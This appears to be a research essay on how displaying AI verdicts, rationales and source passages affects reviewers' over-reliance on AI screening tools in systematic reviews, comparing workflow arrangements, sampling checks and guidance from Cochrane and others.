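Unlike these displays, one display in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) showed only the AI's answer. In a preregistered experiment, 308 American adults each answered eight yes-or-no or either-or factual questions with the help of a fictional AI system called Theta, which was wrong half the time. Theta's answer came with a one-paragraph rationale, three links to web pages, both or neither. Every participant saw each combination once with a right answer and once with a wrong one.

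| Shown with the answer | Correct when Theta was right | Correct when Theta was wrong | Confidence when Theta was wrong (1–7) | Rated quality of justification when Theta was wrong (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 22% | 4.9 | 2.8 |
| Rationale | 78% | 17% | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Links | 73% | 32% | 5.4 | 3.9 |
| Rationale and links | 80% | 23% | 5.6 | 5.4 |

Error detection was very low throughout because the researchers picked questions that fewer than half of pilot participants could answer. The wrong answers tended to look more plausible than the right ones. The differences between rows are therefore more informative than the percentages.

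The rationale made people more likely to accept Theta's answer whether it was right or wrong. Links alone raised error detection from 22% to 32%, or from about 67 people to 98, and did not make people less accurate when Theta was right. When Theta gave both a rationale and links, error detection was about the same as with the answer alone, but people were more confident than with any other display.

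Participants rated the rationale highest of the displays. They gave its justification 5.5 out of 7 whether Theta was right or wrong, so their ratings didn't distinguish good reasons from bad ones. The display with the highest rating for wrong answers produced the lowest error detection. Links changed what people did as well as what they said. When Theta gave a wrong answer without a rationale, people spent 1.4 minutes on the question if they had links and 0.9 minutes if they didn't.

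Much of the benefit probably depended on people opening the links, and 189 of the 308 never did. When Theta was wrong and gave links, people who opened at least one were right 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who opened none. This difference may simply be because careful people are more likely to open links. Even though the pages were relevant and mostly accurate, people who opened a link still accepted nearly two-thirds of the wrong answers.

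More reviewers would presumably read the passage if a screening tool displayed it, because they wouldn't have to click a link. But the links in this experiment led to whole pages by independent publishers, which could contradict Theta. A quote that a model chooses from the paper to support its own verdict is much less likely to contradict that verdict.

Sometimes the passage will reveal the error, though, and the experiment suggests how reviewers might respond. Three of Theta's twelve wrong rationales contained a contradiction. In one, Theta put Brazil's share of South America's population at more than two-thirds, then gave the populations as 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for South America, which makes the share roughly half. People caught 30% of the wrong answers that came with contradictory rationales and 17% of those with consistent ones. The two kinds of rationale came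 with different questions, which may explain some of the difference. Still, people accepted about 70% of the answers that were disproved by their own rationales. A reviewer could similarly read "no falls outcome" beside a quote about a diary of falls and accept the exclusion.

In a smaller study, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people use ChatGPT and asked them to think aloud. Nine thought its responses at least partly showed how it had reached the answer, two of them because it cited sources. Some reviewers may likewise assume that the tool based its decision on the displayed passage, although the screen doesn't indicate this.

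The highlights that Nguyen and colleagues tested also changed behaviour, but for the worse. They were shown with a full chain of reasoning, which may have contributed to this result, since a link to the source in Kim's experiment helped most when no rationale was shown with it.

### Written reasons for rejecting proposals

Unlike fact-checkers, participants in Lane's field experiment selected documents against a set of criteria, as reviewers do in screening. The 228 participants (72 experts and 156 students and recent graduates) screened 48 real proposals for improving access to health care, which MIT Solve, a programme that funds social enterprises, had received for a competition. They decided whether each proposal met five criteria while a timer counted down from two and a half minutes.

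Each person worked under two of three conditions: without AI help, with GPT-4's recommendation on each criterion, or with the recommendation and a written reason. Everyone could read the full application. The written reasons did not include source passages, so the experiment shows what a written reason adds to a recommendation.

The researchers called some criteria objective, meaning that facts could settle them, and others subjective. The table shows how often people's decisions matched GPT-4's, including those of people who hadn't seen its recommendation:

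| GPT-4's recommendation | Working alone | With recommendation | With recommendation and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 78% | 88% | 88% |
| Fail on objective criteria | 59% | 82% | 79% |
| Fail on subjective criteria | 24% | 44% | 56% |

The first column shows how much of the agreement was not due to deference, which the studies of RobotReviewer had no equivalent column to show. People working alone already agreed with most of the passes, and most of the persuasion happened on rejections. Reasons increased persuasion only where the criteria were subjective, by about 12 percentage points.

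Eligibility criteria also include both questions of fact and questions of judgment. In the falls review, participants' ages are a matter of fact, but reviewers could disagree about whether a walking group counts as an exercise class. This experiment suggests that a written reason has the most influence on questions of judgment, which a quote can't settle.

People who agreed with GPT-4 were not necessarily wrong. GPT-4 failed 28 of the 48 proposals because the researchers had set a cutoff meant to reject more than half, which they describe as somewhat arbitrary. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), a later account of the same experiment, reports that people made better decisions with either form of AI help than alone. They complied more when the AI gave reasons, but their decisions were no better than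 with bare recommendations.

Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, reports on a newer version that used an independent expert panel's judgement as the standard. In that analysis, recommendations without reasons improved decisions, while adding reasons led people to follow more of GPT-4's rejections, "substantially increasing false negatives" (false exclusions, in screening terms). People given reasons also correctly overruled GPT-4 less often. Wright gives no figures for either effect, and describes all 228 evaluators as experienced although most were not experts.

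### The cost of checking

People may accept wrong answers because checking them takes too much effort. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh this effort, often without noticing, against what they would gain. In simplified form, a person checks when

chance that the AI is wrong × chance that checking reveals it × value of catching the error > effort of checking

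An explanation reduces over-reliance on an AI if it makes checking the AI's answer much easier than doing the task alone. If reading the explanation takes about as much work as the task itself, people have no more reason to check than before.

The researchers tested this in maze experiments with 731 people. Participants had to find which of four exits a path led to, with help from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Some saw only the AI's answer, while others also saw its route drawn through the maze. When the answer was wrong, the route crossed a wall.

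In small and medium mazes, the drawn route made no clear difference to how many wrong answers people accepted. In the largest mazes (50 by 50 squares), people who saw the route accepted fewer. Written directions ("left, up, right") contained the same information but were no better than the bare answer, presumably because people had to trace them through the maze square by square. When the researchers used blue for the part of the route beyond the wall, the 15 people in that group accepted no wrong answers. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when a correct one earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

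The written directions suggest that a passage may not help reviewers if the tool displays it poorly. A quote in a side panel may contain the right words, but a reviewer who has to search a PDF to see them in context may not bother. Highlighting the words in the paper itself is closer to the drawn route.

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue more broadly that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let a person verify the answer. To support this, they list 29 comparisons from earlier research. In the five where they judged that the explanation allowed verification, people working with the AI beat both the AI alone and people working alone. In 21 of the other 24, they didn't, and in the remaining three, they performed just as well without the explanation, seeing only the AI's answer and confidence score. However, Fok and Weld classified the explanations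 themselves after the results were known, and knowing the results may have influenced which ones they considered verifiable.

Their examples are useful for screening because they show that a highlighted passage can be enough to check some answers but not others. A highlighted sentence from a trusted source naming Ulm as Albert Einstein's birthplace is enough to confirm where he was born. Highlighted praise for a film's special effects isn't enough to show that a review is positive, because the review may end by calling the film terrible. The quote about walking speed in the falls trial is inconclusive in the same way.

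Fok and Weld also point out that even in a maze, checking a route can prove that the exit is reachable but not that it is unreachable, because a route that crosses a wall shows only that this route fails. Similarly, an irrelevant quote doesn't show that the rest of the paper contains nothing relevant.

### What this predicts for an abstract and for a 20-page paper

An abstract, like a small maze, takes little effort to check. Reading one takes about 54 seconds, and highlights saved crowd workers roughly ten seconds, so on this account, showing a passage will do little to reduce over-reliance. Chen and colleagues' experiment fits this prediction, since highlights on short texts did not help tutors catch more of GPT-4's errors.

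A 20-page paper, like a large maze, takes a long time to check. Showing a passage that cuts the reading from seven minutes to half a minute should lead reviewers to check the AI's decisions much more often.

A rough calculation shows the size of the difference. Suppose a tool finds 90% of the eligible studies at either stage of a median review and rejects nearly everything ineligible. The table gives the time a reviewer would need to find one wrong exclusion:

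| Stage | Exclusions for each wrong one | Reading the whole text | Reading with passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstracts | about 900 | 13.5 hours | 11 hours |
| Full papers | about 68 | 8 hours | 34 minutes |

The last column assumes that the passage always exposes the error. If passages exposed only one wrong full-text exclusion in ten, finding one would take nearly six hours, and the reviewer would have missed nine others by then. This assumption is the main reason to treat the prediction for full papers with caution. In the maze experiments, every wrong route visibly crossed a wall, but a wrong exclusion can come with a quote that is accurate and looks relevant.

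This account most strongly supports showing reviewers the source passage when the paper is long and the decision depends on something the paper states. For example, the AI might wrongly include a long paper because it misread a sentence about age. The second condition is not met when the AI excludes a long paper because the trial supposedly never recorded falls, since that decision depends on information the AI did not find.

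Fok and Weld add that accepting a wrong answer can be consistent with a good strategy. If a person is right 60% of the time and the AI 99.999% of the time, the person should follow the AI, even though it will occasionally be wrong. A reviewer who faces 900 exclusions with one error among them could argue similarly for not checking. The argument is weaker in screening because a wrong exclusion does much more harm than a wrong inclusion. Fok and Weld also mention a more selective policy, in which people accept the kind of answer that an AI rarely gets wrong and scrutinise the other kind. A review team could instead decide what to check by how much harm an error would do, accepting the tool's inclusions at the abstract stage and focusing its checks on exclusions.

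### Results that effort doesn't explain

The account explains why explanations often fail to help, but it explains less well why they do harm. In the mazes, people over-relied on the AI about as much with hard-to-check written directions as with a bare answer. But in the experiment by Kim and colleagues, rationales made people accept more wrong answers, and Wright reports the same for the proposals.

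One possible reason is that the maze players knew how often the AI failed. They had practised with it and received immediate feedback, and it was wrong in one of every five practice mazes. The researchers also left out of the display anything that might raise trust. Theta's users got no feedback, and a fluent rationale may have convinced them that an error was unlikely. That belief reduces the first term in the formula above, so people check less even if checking has become easier. Reviewers who work through hundreds of exclusions rarely get feedback either.

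The fact-checking results are harder to reconcile with the account. Workers who saw both the rationale and the passages spent 2.7 minutes on each claim and still accepted most of the wrong verdicts. Checking apparently did not take too much effort for them, but either it was inconclusive or the verdict had already shaped how they read the passages.

In *The effects of explanations on automation bias*, Vered, Livni and colleagues (2023) tested explanations they had designed using cognitive principles in a version of the game Coloured Trails and in a simulated radiology task. They found that the explanations did not reduce over-reliance on the automated advice, and sometimes increased it, but did reduce completion time and often improved accuracy.

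This combination resembles the one in the invented table at the start, where passages made a reviewer more accurate overall but worse at catching errors. It doesn't necessarily refute the cost-of-checking account. People may have finished sooner because the explanations made checking easier, or because they checked less. But unless researchers measure the effort of checking separately, a supporter of the account can attribute any disappointing result to explanations that were too hard to use.

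Romeo and Conti (2025) were similarly cautious in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, a wider review of 35 studies with 19,774 participants. They concluded that explanations are often not enough to improve decisions or reduce over-reliance. They considered it more promising to have people verify answers themselves, for example by deciding before they see the AI's answer. The review includes the study by Vered and colleagues, so the two are not independent evidence. It excludes preprints and conference papers, so it does not cover the experiment with Theta.

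The findings about the form of explanations are hard to turn into design advice. Jacobs and colleagues found that simplistic explanations left people most vulnerable to wrong recommendations, whereas Cecil and colleagues found that complex ones overloaded people. Either result could fit the cost-of-checking account, since a simple explanation may leave out what people need to check and a complex one may take too long to read.

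The review's closest equivalent to a highlighted passage is a heatmap, which colours the part of a medical image that an AI marks as important. Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues gave heatmaps to radiologists reading mammograms. According to Romeo and Conti, the heatmaps improved accuracy only when the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, the heatmaps encouraged overdiagnosis, probably because the radiologists concentrated on the coloured areas and neglected the rest. The people who inspected chocolate moulds seemed to do the same.

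Matzen and colleagues, whose study is also in the review, found that people had more difficulty noticing when the AI missed a target than when it raised a false alarm. If this carries over to screening, reviewers will find false exclusions harder to notice than false inclusions, whatever the tool displays.

Most participants in the experiments with passages and rationales were not experts, and expertise would probably help. Dratsch and colleagues tested 27 radiologists on mammograms, some with wrong AI scores. Wrong scores cut accuracy from 80% to 20% among the least experienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced. Experienced reviewers might therefore catch more errors than the crowd workers did, but a wrong verdict could still mislead them often. Digital Health Insights describes an experiment in which primary care physicians and lay people judged images of skin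 lesions. They saw an AI's prediction alone, with a written explanation from a language model, or with images of similar conditions. The lay people were easily swayed when the AI sounded confident.

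## When in the workflow reviewers see the passage, and whether they check it

The radiologists misled by wrong AI scores saw those scores while reading the mammograms. A screening team can avoid this because it controls when reviewers see the tool's verdict and passage. The team can show both from the start or hide them until the reviewer has decided. It can also use the AI as an independent second screener and show passages only where the AI and the reviewer disagree, or accept the tool's exclusions and have people check a sample.

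### One wrong exclusion in a thousand

Suppose a search finds 10,000 records, 300 of them eligible, and the tool has 97% sensitivity and 93% specificity, as Elicit reports for its abstract screening. The tool keeps 291 eligible records and 679 ineligible ones. It excludes the other 9,030, including nine eligible records, so about one in 1,000 exclusions is wrong.

Crowd workers took a median of 23.43 seconds to read a long abstract without highlights and 13.09 seconds with them. At those speeds, checking every exclusion would take about 59 hours without highlights or 33 hours with them. The workers checked only one criterion, so a real reviewer would be slower. At 54 seconds an abstract, the check would take 135 hours. The hours below are therefore useful for comparing the arrangements but not for planning a review.

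Suppose also that a reviewer working alone keeps 82% of eligible records and rejects 98% of ineligible ones, close to the human rates in the studies described earlier, and that the reviewer's misses are unrelated to the tool's.

| Arrangement | Hours of reading | Eligible studies lost (of 300) |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict and passage from the start, every exclusion checked | 33 | 5 to 9 |
| Reviewer decides on every record first, then sees both | at least 65 | 2 to 5 |
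| AI as second screener, passages only in disagreements | 68 | about 2 |
| People check 300 of the exclusions | 1 to 2 | about 9 |

The range in the first row depends on how many of the nine errors the reviewer catches. Fact-checkers who saw a rationale and passages caught 43% of wrong verdicts, which would leave five errors here. The catch rate in Song was zero, which would leave all nine. In the second row, the reviewer at first keeps about seven of the nine studies that the tool rejects. The review loses two studies if the reviewer sticks to those seven decisions, and five if the reviewer switches to the tool's decision in half of them. The third row assumes that whoever settles the disagreements makes no mistakes.

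Two people reading every record without a tool would need 130 hours. If the review kept every record that either of them kept, it would lose about ten eligible studies, slightly more than with the tool alone. With one person and the tool, it would lose only two, because the tool finds nearly all the studies the person misses. Real losses would be higher to the extent that both miss the same studies.

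### Verdict and passage from the start

Showing the AI's answer beside each record during screening is the quickest way to check every exclusion, and it gives the tool the most influence. *AISysRev* (Huotala, Kuutila and colleagues, 2026) describes a free abstract-screening tool that lets reviewers work with no AI input, with the models' answers beside each record, or from a list that puts the most likely inclusions first. Each model gives a yes or no, a rating from 1 to 7 and a probability, but the tool doesn't highlight a passage. A reviewer who sees three models agree may treat their answers as independent, although models often make the same mistakes.

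Two of the developers tried the tool on 137 papers while updating their own review of time pressure in software engineering. They found 113 papers easy to judge, and the models generally got these right. The other 24 were borderline, and the models often got them wrong.

One borderline paper proposed a program for classifying comments in source code. Its abstract mentioned only as background that time pressure can lead programmers to take shortcuts. The models often kept papers like this, and their output gave the mention of time pressure as the reason. The abstract of another paper, about hackathons, listed time pressure among the things that helped participants learn. The developers kept this paper because the remark followed the words "the findings suggest", which implied that the paper had evidence. The models often excluded it.

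In both cases, the developers relied on where the sentence stood in the abstract. Reviewers would still have that clue if the sentence were highlighted within the abstract, but not if it were quoted in a side panel. The developers were also experts who had screened thousands of papers on the topic, so they were unusually likely to notice. The trial didn't compare people working with and without the tool, and Huotala and colleagues list that comparison as future work.

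The ranked list also shows reviewers how the tool rated each record, so a reviewer who reaches record 5,000 knows it was rated as probably irrelevant. Huotala and colleagues suggest that a rapid review might stop after ten exclusions in a row. That rule is risky even with a perfect reviewer. If one in ten of the next records is eligible, there is about a 35% chance that the next ten will all be ineligible. Sung, Altahsh and Garrison (2026), in *AI-Assisted Systematic Review*, ranked abstracts for several Cochrane reviews with GPT-5 and with ASReview, an older screening program. Some of the studies in the finished reviews ranked low, and Sung and colleagues concluded that people still need to read every abstract.

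### Deciding first

If reviewers have to record a decision before the AI's verdict appears, the verdict can't shape how they first read the abstract. Romeo and Conti considered this kind of design more promising than explanations. Islam and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues on "cognitive forcing", which means designing software so that people have to think before they accept an AI's answer, for example by deciding first. Cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance, but people rated it less useful than designs that let them act quickly.

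The experiment wasn't about screening, and it leaves open what happens when the reviewer and the tool disagree. A reviewer who decides to keep the falls trial, and then sees "exclude" beside an accurate quote about walking speed, may still change their mind. Deciding first protects the review only to the extent that the first decision determines what happens to the record. A team could send every record the reviewer initially kept to full-text screening, even if the reviewer changed their mind after seeing the tool's answer.

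Even without that rule, having reviewers decide before they see the tool's verdict produces a useful record. The software can store their decisions from before and after they see it, so the team can count how often reviewers changed their minds and later check whether they were right to. If the verdict is on the screen from the start, the team can't tell from the log whether a reviewer agreed with the tool or deferred to it.

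However, the passage then no longer saves any reading, so the reviewer in the example needs 65 hours instead of 33. The team can't save much time by giving the reviewer only the excluded records, because a reviewer who knows the tool has rejected everything on the list has in effect already seen its verdicts.

Deciding before seeing the passage takes much more time at the full-text stage. The tool passes on 970 papers, which would take about 113 hours to read at seven minutes each, or eight hours at half a minute per passage. But most of the tool's errors at this stage are false inclusions. It has kept 679 ineligible papers, so a reviewer who checks its inclusions will find an error in seven papers out of ten and has good reason to stay alert. A team without time to decide first at both stages could do so for abstracts and show passages from the start for full papers. It would still need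 to be careful with papers that the tool marks for exclusion at the full-text stage.

### Passages only where the reviewer and the tool disagree

In the third arrangement, the reviewer finishes all the records before seeing any of the tool's answers. This also prevents the reviewer from starting to imitate the tool, which may happen when they see its answers record by record.

In the example, the reviewer and the tool would disagree on about 900 records, 60 of them eligible. Someone settling these disagreements would therefore see an eligible study about once in every 15 records, compared with once in 1,000 when checking all the exclusions. The passages are also most useful here, because the tool can support an inclusion by quoting the abstract. About 720 of the disagreements are records that the tool kept and the reviewer rejected, including about 50 eligible studies.

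The reviewer kept the other 190 or so records, but the tool rejected them. Only about seven are eligible, and for those the passage can do harm by giving the reviewer a reason to abandon a correct decision. The team could keep all 190, which would add about 22 hours of full-text reading and prevent the loss of up to seven studies. Alternatively, a third person could settle these cases without knowing which decision came from the tool.

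Moghaddam and Alipour (2026), in *ARISMA*, propose guidelines for AI-assisted reviews that lean towards this arrangement when the stakes are high. They developed them from published research and interviews with 21 specialists. The guidelines give the AI one of three roles in abstract screening:

| Tier | What the AI may do | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Low trust | Rank or label records | Screen every record |
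| Moderate trust | Recommend exclusions | Check every exclusion until the tool reaches a preset sensitivity in a pilot |
| High consequence | Act as second reviewer, filter or ranking aid | Keep the decision to exclude |

The high-consequence tier covers reviews that will inform clinical guidelines or combine results statistically. Even there, a team may let the AI exclude records on its own if it has evidence from its own field and explains why. In the moderate tier, the protection depends on whether reviewers can see the AI's verdict when they check every exclusion, which the rule leaves to the team. If they can, this is the first arrangement, with all its risks; if they can't, it is much closer to the third.

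For full papers, Moghaddam and Alipour want people to make the final decision by consensus. They recommend having the AI cite a page or section for each judgement and rejecting any judgement without one. This is a sensible default for exclusions, since it returns a paper to the reviewers when the tool has nothing to quote. The rule doesn't help when the tool quotes an accurate but inconclusive passage, like the sentence about walking speed.

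Having a person as one of the two screeners matters because two models can make the same mistake. In *From Sentiment Classification to Actionable and Responsible Feedback*, two models screened titles and abstracts independently, and people handled the disagreements and borderline records. This saves far more time than pairing a person with a model, because nobody has to read every record, but a study that both models confidently reject never reaches a person. In the same review's full-text check, both models wrongly excluded the same four papers.

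A team can also divide the work by stage. *Evaluating AI-based Scientific Knowledge Synthesis with Epidemiological Systematic Reviews* compared three ways of reaching a full-text decision with the same model:

| Who screens the abstracts | Recall after full-text screening | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| The model | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| People | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| Nobody (the model reads every full paper) | 0.89 | 0.73 |

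The comparison favours human abstract screening, which looks best, because the researchers measured recall against decisions by the review's own team. If that team also made the abstract decisions, the human stage could hardly lose a study that counted as eligible. The last row is more informative. Skipping the abstract stage recovered about two-fifths of the lost studies without any human work, but it took 2.3 times as long to run and raised the cost of converting papers to text from about $37 to $303.

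### Checking a sample

Checking 300 of the 9,030 exclusions takes an hour or two. Even a reviewer who recognises every error in that sample has a 74% chance of finding none of the nine errors.

If the team finds no errors in a sample of 300 exclusions, it can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 1% of all the exclusions are wrong. There could still be about 90 false exclusions, in which case the tool's sensitivity would be 76% instead of 97%.

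Moghaddam and Alipour cite a review of opioid policies in which GPT-4 proposed excluding 41,742 of 43,480 records. The estimated rate of false exclusions was zero, with an upper confidence limit of 5%. If that rate is the share of exclusions that were wrong, the upper limit corresponds to nearly 2,100 wrongly excluded records, more than the 1,738 that GPT-4 kept.

Sampling works better when errors are common. Lee needed only ten records to find a problem in Song's review because about one in 13 exclusions was an error. A sample is therefore a reasonable way to detect that a tool is failing badly, but a poor way to certify that it is doing well.

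The team could instead check the exclusions that the tool was least sure about. This would probably find more errors per hour, but the team would learn little about how many errors remain among the other exclusions, and it would miss the low-ranked studies that Sung and colleagues found.

The team should probably hide the passages from whoever checks the sample, whichever records it picks. The sample is meant to measure how often the tool is wrong, and a checker who accepts a plausible quote will make the tool look more accurate than it is. Showing the passages would save less than an hour on 300 records. Lee's blind check of Song's exclusions is a good model.

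### Staying alert, and measuring it

A reviewer who checks all 9,030 exclusions with passages will come across a wrong one about every three and a half hours. In most of the experiments on explanations, the AI was wrong at least a fifth of the time, or 200 times as often, so participants had much more reason to be suspicious. A reviewer who has just confirmed a thousand correct exclusions may catch a smaller share of the errors than they did.

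The team can't tell from the number of overrides whether a reviewer is still paying attention, because a perfect reviewer would overturn only nine exclusions and one who had stopped reading would overturn none. Moghaddam and Alipour recommend testing the tool again if people start overriding it more often, which is a good way to notice that the tool has got worse. An override rate that falls to zero is also worth investigating, because the reviewer may have become less careful.

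A team could measure reviewers' attention directly by planting errors. Some airport X-ray systems do something similar, projecting images of weapons onto scans of real bags. Moghaddam and Alipour already recommend testing the model with a set of sentinel records whose correct classification the team knows. The team could also use eligible sentinels to test its reviewers, by attaching a false "exclude" verdict and a plausible passage to each record and mixing these records in with the real exclusions.

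Suppose the team plants 30 such records and the reviewer catches 18 (60%). If the reviewer also finds five real errors, there were probably around eight real errors in total, and about three remain. The estimate is rough because, with only 30 planted records, the true catch rate could be anywhere from about 42% to 75%.

The planted errors also have to be as hard to spot as real ones. If the team attaches absurd verdicts to obviously eligible studies, the reviewer will catch nearly all of them and the result will be falsely reassuring. Errors that the tool made in a pilot would work better. Planting 30 raises the error rate from one in 1,000 to about one in 230, which may make the reviewer more alert. Reviewers should know in advance that the list contains planted errors, and the team has to restore those records afterwards.

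The same method could test whether showing passages changes how many errors reviewers catch. The software would show a passage with a random half of the planted errors and only the verdict with the other half. If passages cut the catch rate from 60% to 30%, as in the invented table at the start, the team would need about 42 planted errors in each half for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is a lot for one review, but several teams could pool their results.

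### What the joint guidance requires

Cochrane, the Campbell Collaboration, JBI and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence, four of the main organisations for systematic reviews, published a joint *Position statement on artificial intelligence (AI) use in evidence synthesis* (2025). Under the statement, review authors should fully report any use of AI that makes or suggests judgements, including all four arrangements.

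The Responsible AI in Evidence Synthesis (RAISE) project gives more detailed advice, sorting uses of AI by the safeguards they need. Cochrane reproduces its definitions. "Human verification" typically means that a person reads the tool's entire output and corrects it where necessary. "Validation within the review" means that the team tests the tool on its own review and finds that it performs well enough, for example about as well as a person.

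*Exploring responsible AI use in evidence synthesis*, by Flemyng and Lenkewitz, puts any use of AI in screening in the validation category. But *Right tool, right job*, a June 2026 Cochrane post by Flemyng, lets teams that use language models choose between verification and validation.

A passage can speed up verification, but it can't replace validation, which needs many eligible studies and decisions that people made without the tool's help. To be 95% confident that a tool's sensitivity is at least 95%, a team would have to test it on 59 eligible studies and find that it kept them all. In the example, finding that many would mean screening about 2,000 random records by hand, which would take 13 hours at the faster crowd-worker pace for plain text. A tool with a true sensitivity of 97% would pass this test only about one time in six.

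Most teams will have to accept less certainty, and Flemyng acknowledges that there is no agreement on what counts as good enough. Cochrane has set provisional limits for CESAR, its own trial of AI tools. It drops a tool if its measured sensitivity in screening is below 80%, or if the upper end of the confidence interval is below 95%. These limits are lenient when there are few eligible studies, since a tool that kept 27 of 30 would stay in the trial. That is less of a problem for CESAR, which collects data from many reviews, than for a single team that copies its rule.

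Flemyng and Lenkewitz also describe how a team might choose an arrangement for abstract screening. If the tool performs well enough, it can make the decisions, with disagreements flagged and every decision open to audit. If not, it only makes suggestions and the team decides. This approach puts weaker tools in the arrangement most prone to over-reliance, although it seems cautious. Reviewers may be more alert when a tool errs often, but only if they find out that it does.

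Cochrane's suggested wording for reporting AI use includes any steps the authors took to review, verify or override the output, but not whether reviewers saw the tool's answer before making their own decision. Without that detail, a reader can't tell whether "a reviewer checked all exclusions" means that the reviewer judged each record independently or only confirmed the tool's decisions.

Gartlehner's *Cochrane Evaluation of (Semi-) Automated Review Methods* (CESAR) describes a plan to compare human-only, semi-automated and fully automated screening in 10 to 15 updates of Cochrane reviews. The results, due in late 2026, may provide some of the missing evidence. If the same tool screens the same records with and without human checking, the difference in sensitivity will show how many false exclusions people corrected. The design doesn't separate the effect of showing reviewers the passage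 from the effect of showing them the AI's verdict.

### What reviewers say they trust

A few years ago, people worried that reviewers trusted these tools too little. In *A question of trust*, O'Connor, Tsafnat and colleagues (2019) tried to explain why screening software was still rare after more than a decade of research. They argued that reviewers would need evidence that the tools were at least as accurate as current practice, and would need to see respected teams using them. Otherwise, a team might fear that a journal or funder would reject its methods. A source passage provides neither kind of reassurance. Reviewers who trust a tool because of its reputation may feel less need to read the passages.

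In *Understanding expectations for evidence synthesis when using AI*, Flemyng (2025) surveyed 92 people about how accurate AI-assisted reviews should be. CESAR's sensitivity limits come from their answers. A quarter of respondents would have accepted 80% or less, and another quarter wanted 95% or more. Some were confused about what recall and precision meant, so the figures are approximate.

Respondents supported using AI as long as its errors didn't affect a review's findings. This condition is reasonable but hard to check. In the example, reviewers would have to identify the nine lost studies before they could know whether those studies would have changed the findings.

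The survey by Islam and colleagues suggests that some people now trust AI output readily. Their assistant, CoSLR, has checkpoints where the user must approve its work before it continues. After about 15 minutes of use, 22 of the 63 participants, mostly students and researchers in software engineering, rated their trust in its unchecked summaries and reports at 4 or 5 out of 5. Another 22 chose the midpoint, and 19 chose 1 or 2. High ratings were less common among those who identified as researchers (30%) than among the rest (43.5%), but the difference could easily be due to chance.

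These ratings of stated trust are weak evidence about screening, because CoSLR users chose the papers themselves and had no AI verdict to accept. No participant completed a full review, either. Participants who expected the tool to save more time also tended to trust it more, which may just reflect a general enthusiasm for AI.

In written comments, some participants asked for clearer links between CoSLR's output and the papers behind it, and Islam and colleagues recommend showing that evidence. They also note that a user can pass each checkpoint with a single click. For decisions such as inclusion and exclusion, they suggest more demanding checkpoints, which might require the user to open a cited source before continuing. But in the experiment with Theta, people often failed to reject a wrong answer even after opening a link.
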